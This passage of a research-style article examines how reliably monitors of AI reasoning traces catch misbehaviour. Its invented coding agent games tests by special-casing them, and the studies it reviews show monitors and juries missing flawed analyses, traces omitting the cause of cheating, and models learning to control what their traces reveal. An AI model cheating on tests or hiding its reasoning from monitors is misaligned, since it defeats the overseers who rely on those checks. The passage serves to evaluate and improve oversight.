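If the probe detects only 80% of such cases, the estimate rises to 20.4 / 0.7, or about 29. Ignoring chance, the detection rate can't be below 67% here, because the estimate would then exceed 36. The researcher can't measure the detection rate on cheats that the trace mentions, because the text may make those easier for the probe to detect. Cases with identical text and a different hidden instruction are better for measuring it. In the last row of the table below, the probe detected 40 of 50 such cases.

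| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats the monitor missed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 38–52% |
| Misses with evidence in the trace | 54 of 90 (60%) | 50–70% |
| Remaining misses with evidence in the activations, if the probe detects all such cases | 23 of 36 | 16–28 |
| The same, with a detection rate estimated at 80% | 29 of 36 | 20–36 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula used for the last two ranges, which allow for chance in both the 36 cases and the runs used to measure the probe. They don't cover systematic mistakes, such as experts overlooking subtle evidence. More skilled experts might move some of the 36 into the method-failure group, so 36 is best read as an upper estimate of the proxy failures.

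Small validation sets can make a corrected figure very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error is that large mostly because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a test barely separates the two groups. If a probe had a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, one extra flag would change the estimate by five cases, compared with about one for the probe in the example.

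The correction can also show that a detector has found nothing. Subelack and colleagues ran AI software on the 82 cancers in which radiologists saw no signs, and 11 (13.4%) scored at least 50 out of 100. Among women without breast cancer, 13.4% also scored that high, so the corrected estimate is zero, though they count the 11 cancers as some evidence that the software can identify cancers that radiologists can't see.

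Even 23 well-supported cases might reflect the kind of task rather than the cheating itself. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites a finding that probes could predict whether a model had answered a question correctly when given only activations from descriptions of the things the question mentioned. The paper therefore compares monitors trained on activations from the original run with monitors trained on other activations from the same model. In the invented example, the researcher would train a second probe on activations recorded while the agent reads only a description of each task. If the second probe flags nearly as many of the 36, the first may have learned only which tasks the agent tends to cheat on.

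The counts also show how much each repair could achieve. A monitor that read traces as well as the experts would catch at most 164 of the 200 cheats, compared with 110 now. Adding the probe might catch about 23 more, but at its current threshold it would also flag 1,000 of every 10,000 honest runs, ten times as many as the monitor does. A probe that is good enough for a diagnosis can therefore still raise too many false alarms for everyday use.

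### Misjudged security analyses

Li and colleagues combined several of these tests in two studies of open models. In their security study, which includes the bogus null-character flaw, DeepSeek-14B looked for vulnerabilities in code across 200 tasks. They asked whether the model's activations contained the steps of its analysis and whether a jury of language models could judge that analysis.

The probes detected whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their ranking scores (AUC) were 0.84–0.98, but classifiers given only the same text did about as well. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers was no greater when the model reread its own analysis than when it read one by a larger model, DeepSeek-70B. These results give no reason to think that the activations held information that the text didn't. For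 170 of the 200 outputs, the researchers' software had kept only the explanation that followed the reasoning, so the probes mostly didn't test the reasoning trace.

The intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Li and colleagues took the direction that a probe used to detect when the model identified a vulnerability, and held activations along that direction at their average value while the model wrote a new analysis. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5–11 for each of five random directions. It also removed the identification step in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained one.

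The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that a standard correction for two tests would require. With only five random directions, the real one would rank first by chance one time in six. Software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, so the true number of changes may be higher than 15. The result suggests that the model uses something along this direction, but a repeat with perhaps 100 control directions would be much more convincing. Li and colleagues don't claim that the direction controls only the step it is named after.

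The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, and it matched the human label in 25 of 59 cases (42%). Always answering "correct" would have matched 31 (53%). The jury's 95% range is about 31–55%, so it may not be worse than always answering "correct". Li and colleagues deliberately included more monitor errors in the test set than would normally occur, which makes the comparison less favorable to the jury.

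The definition of the labels may explain part of the shortfall. The rule for turning the jurors' answers into a label allowed "incorrect" only for an analysis that was wrong about whether a vulnerability existed. An analysis that was right about that but gave a false explanation would get "partially correct" at worst. Across three monitored models, the jury labeled as "incorrect" only four of the 34 analyses that the human reviewer had rejected. Under a stricter rule that required quotations from the code, the jury accepted almost nothing.

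The best evidence of a method failure comes from a second human expert, who read the same material as the jury. The two experts' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. Some of that gap probably comes from the extra monitor errors in the test set, so it is a poor guide to how often the jury would fail in ordinary use. The gap is much stronger evidence that at least some failures, like the null-character case, came from the jury itself.

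A different jury, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did slightly better on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct. For DeepSeek-14B it was right in 42 of 59 cases, compared with 39 for the original jury. The new jury's improvement over the simple rule had a p-value of 0.033, compared with 0.12 for the original jury's, but the new jury got only three more cases right than the original. Google's model also returned usable votes on just 15 of the 59 cases, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether mixing developers helps.

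By the diagnosis table, the study's clear failures count as method failures without any help from the probes or the intervention.

### An easy monitoring task with no mechanism found

In their other study, Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. The model chose the endorsed option in 112 cases. In 48 of those, it had answered correctly without the endorsement, so the endorsement plausibly caused the change.

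The monitor, GPT-5.4, scored perfectly on 22 of these cases (95% range 85–100%), which someone guessing would do about once in four million attempts. But the rule that reads only the final answer did equally well, so the result is strong evidence that the task was easy and doesn't indicate that the trace helped.

The researchers then searched for a small part of the model that carried the professor's influence. They copied activations from the run without the endorsement into the run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned:

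restoration = (patched margin − hinted margin) / (clean margin − hinted margin)

The margin is how strongly the model favours the correct option over the endorsed one. Suppose it is 4 without the endorsement, −2 with it and 1 after the copying. The endorsement lowered the margin by 6 and the copying raised it by 3, so the restoration is 3 / 6, or 50%. A part that carried the influence should restore more of the margin in runs where the endorsement changed the answer than in runs where it didn't.

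None of seven tests found such a part. One scan, covering six layers and 24 token positions, found places with the expected difference, but among 144 places, some would probably show it by chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers tested the best places on other cases.

This is weak evidence that no compact mechanism exists. The scan covered only 33 changed runs and 33 controls. The measure is also uneven across controls, because if the endorsement barely moved the margin in a control run, the denominator is close to zero and almost any disturbance can look like full restoration. The influence may also be spread across the model, or enter at untested layers and positions.

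Traces mentioned the professor in 73% of the 30 cases that the researchers could label clearly. The researchers compared these mentions with restoration to see whether a mention went with a stronger internal effect. The correlation was 0.58 among the nine changed cases, but with so few cases it could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the traces are faithful.

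### Reporting tested and assumed links

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should publish a short *licensing statement* with it. "Licensing" here means that the evidence justifies a conclusion. The statement names the property, the record and the monitor, then lists every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict that the conclusion needs. Each link gets one of three labels:

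- tested and supported
- tested and unsupported, which includes inconclusive results
- assumed, with a note on how someone could test it

A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs. It is conditionally licensed if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. This is how the statement might look for the invented example before the researcher has run the intervention:

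| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Decide whether the monitor can be the only check on a coding agent |
| Property | Cheating: the submitted code special-cases a test |
| Record and monitor | Raw traces, read by one language model with a fixed prompt and a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Scope | 200 confirmed cheats by one agent |
| Computation → trace | Tested, unsupported: experts found no sign of cheating in 36 traces |
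| Trace → monitor | Tested, supported for partial detection: the monitor caught 110 of 200 (range 48–62%) |
| Computation → probe's signal | Assumed: removing the probe's direction and comparing the cheating rate would test it |
| Licensed | Using the monitor's flags to choose runs for review |
| Conditionally licensed | Treating the probe's signal as part of what led the agent to cheat |
| Not licensed | Treating an unflagged run as honest |

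The statement makes it hard to mistake "the monitor catches many cheats" for "an unflagged run is safe". But the labels don't show degree, so a monitor that catches 55% of cheats and one that catches 99% could both have a "supported" link. The entry therefore needs the detection rate, the range and the false-alarm rate.

A licensed conclusion may not be very useful. Li and colleagues use their authority study to fill in a statement for a university that audits a tutoring assistant. The statement licenses using GPT-5.4 to flag answers that a professor's endorsement has swayed. But that monitor had the correct answers, and a university that had them could find the same cases by checking the assistant's answers against them. The template calls for a baseline, and this example shows why a reader should look at it before the labels.

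Davies and Bearman propose a different report for AI developers, with one indicator for each of five conditions. The model must need its trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must provide information that the actions don't. When several indicators look bad, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. This rule is sensible for deciding where to look, but it doesn't show how many misses each broken condition caused. In the invented example, faithfulness comes before detection, so the rule would point to the traces, although 54 of the 90 misses came from the monitor.

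Under their proposal, developers would have to disclose important differences between the monitoring system they tested and the one they actually use. A licensing statement should include these differences too, because a diagnosis based on raw traces, for instance, may not apply to a deployed monitor that reads summaries.

### Better monitors and partial monitoring

Li and colleagues argue that a better monitor still wouldn't show that traces are faithful, since it could succeed from the answer alone. They are responding to the objection that stronger monitors will soon close the gap and make all this work less important. They accept that newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably make better jurors, and that future monitors may match or exceed experts on tasks like coding. A better monitor would also be harder to evaluate. Once it may be better than the people who label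 the cases, disagreement with them no longer means that it is wrong, so researchers need other evidence, such as the result of running the reported exploit.

The objection is right about method failures. In the invented example, a monitor as good as the experts would catch 54 of the misses, which is the largest single improvement available. It would catch few of the other 36 unless it found clues the experts overlooked. Some influences may leave no clue that any reader could find in one trace alone, as in the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied.

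The monitored models are changing too. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its trace. According to Davies and Bearman, though, Google DeepMind reported no such increase for Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of its traces. If the broader decline that Taylor and colleagues reported continues, traces will contain less evidence for even a better monitor to find. Suppose that in the next version of the invented agent, only 60% of cheats leave evidence in the trace, compared with 82% now. Even a perfect reader would then catch only 120 of 200 cheats, compared with the 110 that the flawed monitor catches today.

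Another objection is that partial monitoring is good enough. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, even though it will miss some misbehaviour, as every known form of oversight does. Li and colleagues don't dispute this. They object to claims broader than the evidence, and ask researchers to specify the monitor, test cases, baseline and kind of failure for each result.

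Whether partial monitoring is enough depends partly on whether the monitor misses cases at random. If it has a 55% chance of catching each cheat independently, an agent that cheats five times has a 98% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.98). But if one kind of cheat never leaves evidence in the trace, the monitor has no basis for catching it, however often the agent repeats it. A developer who knows only the 55% rate can't tell these situations apart, so the researcher should also report which kinds of cheating make up the 36 misses with no evidence in the trace.
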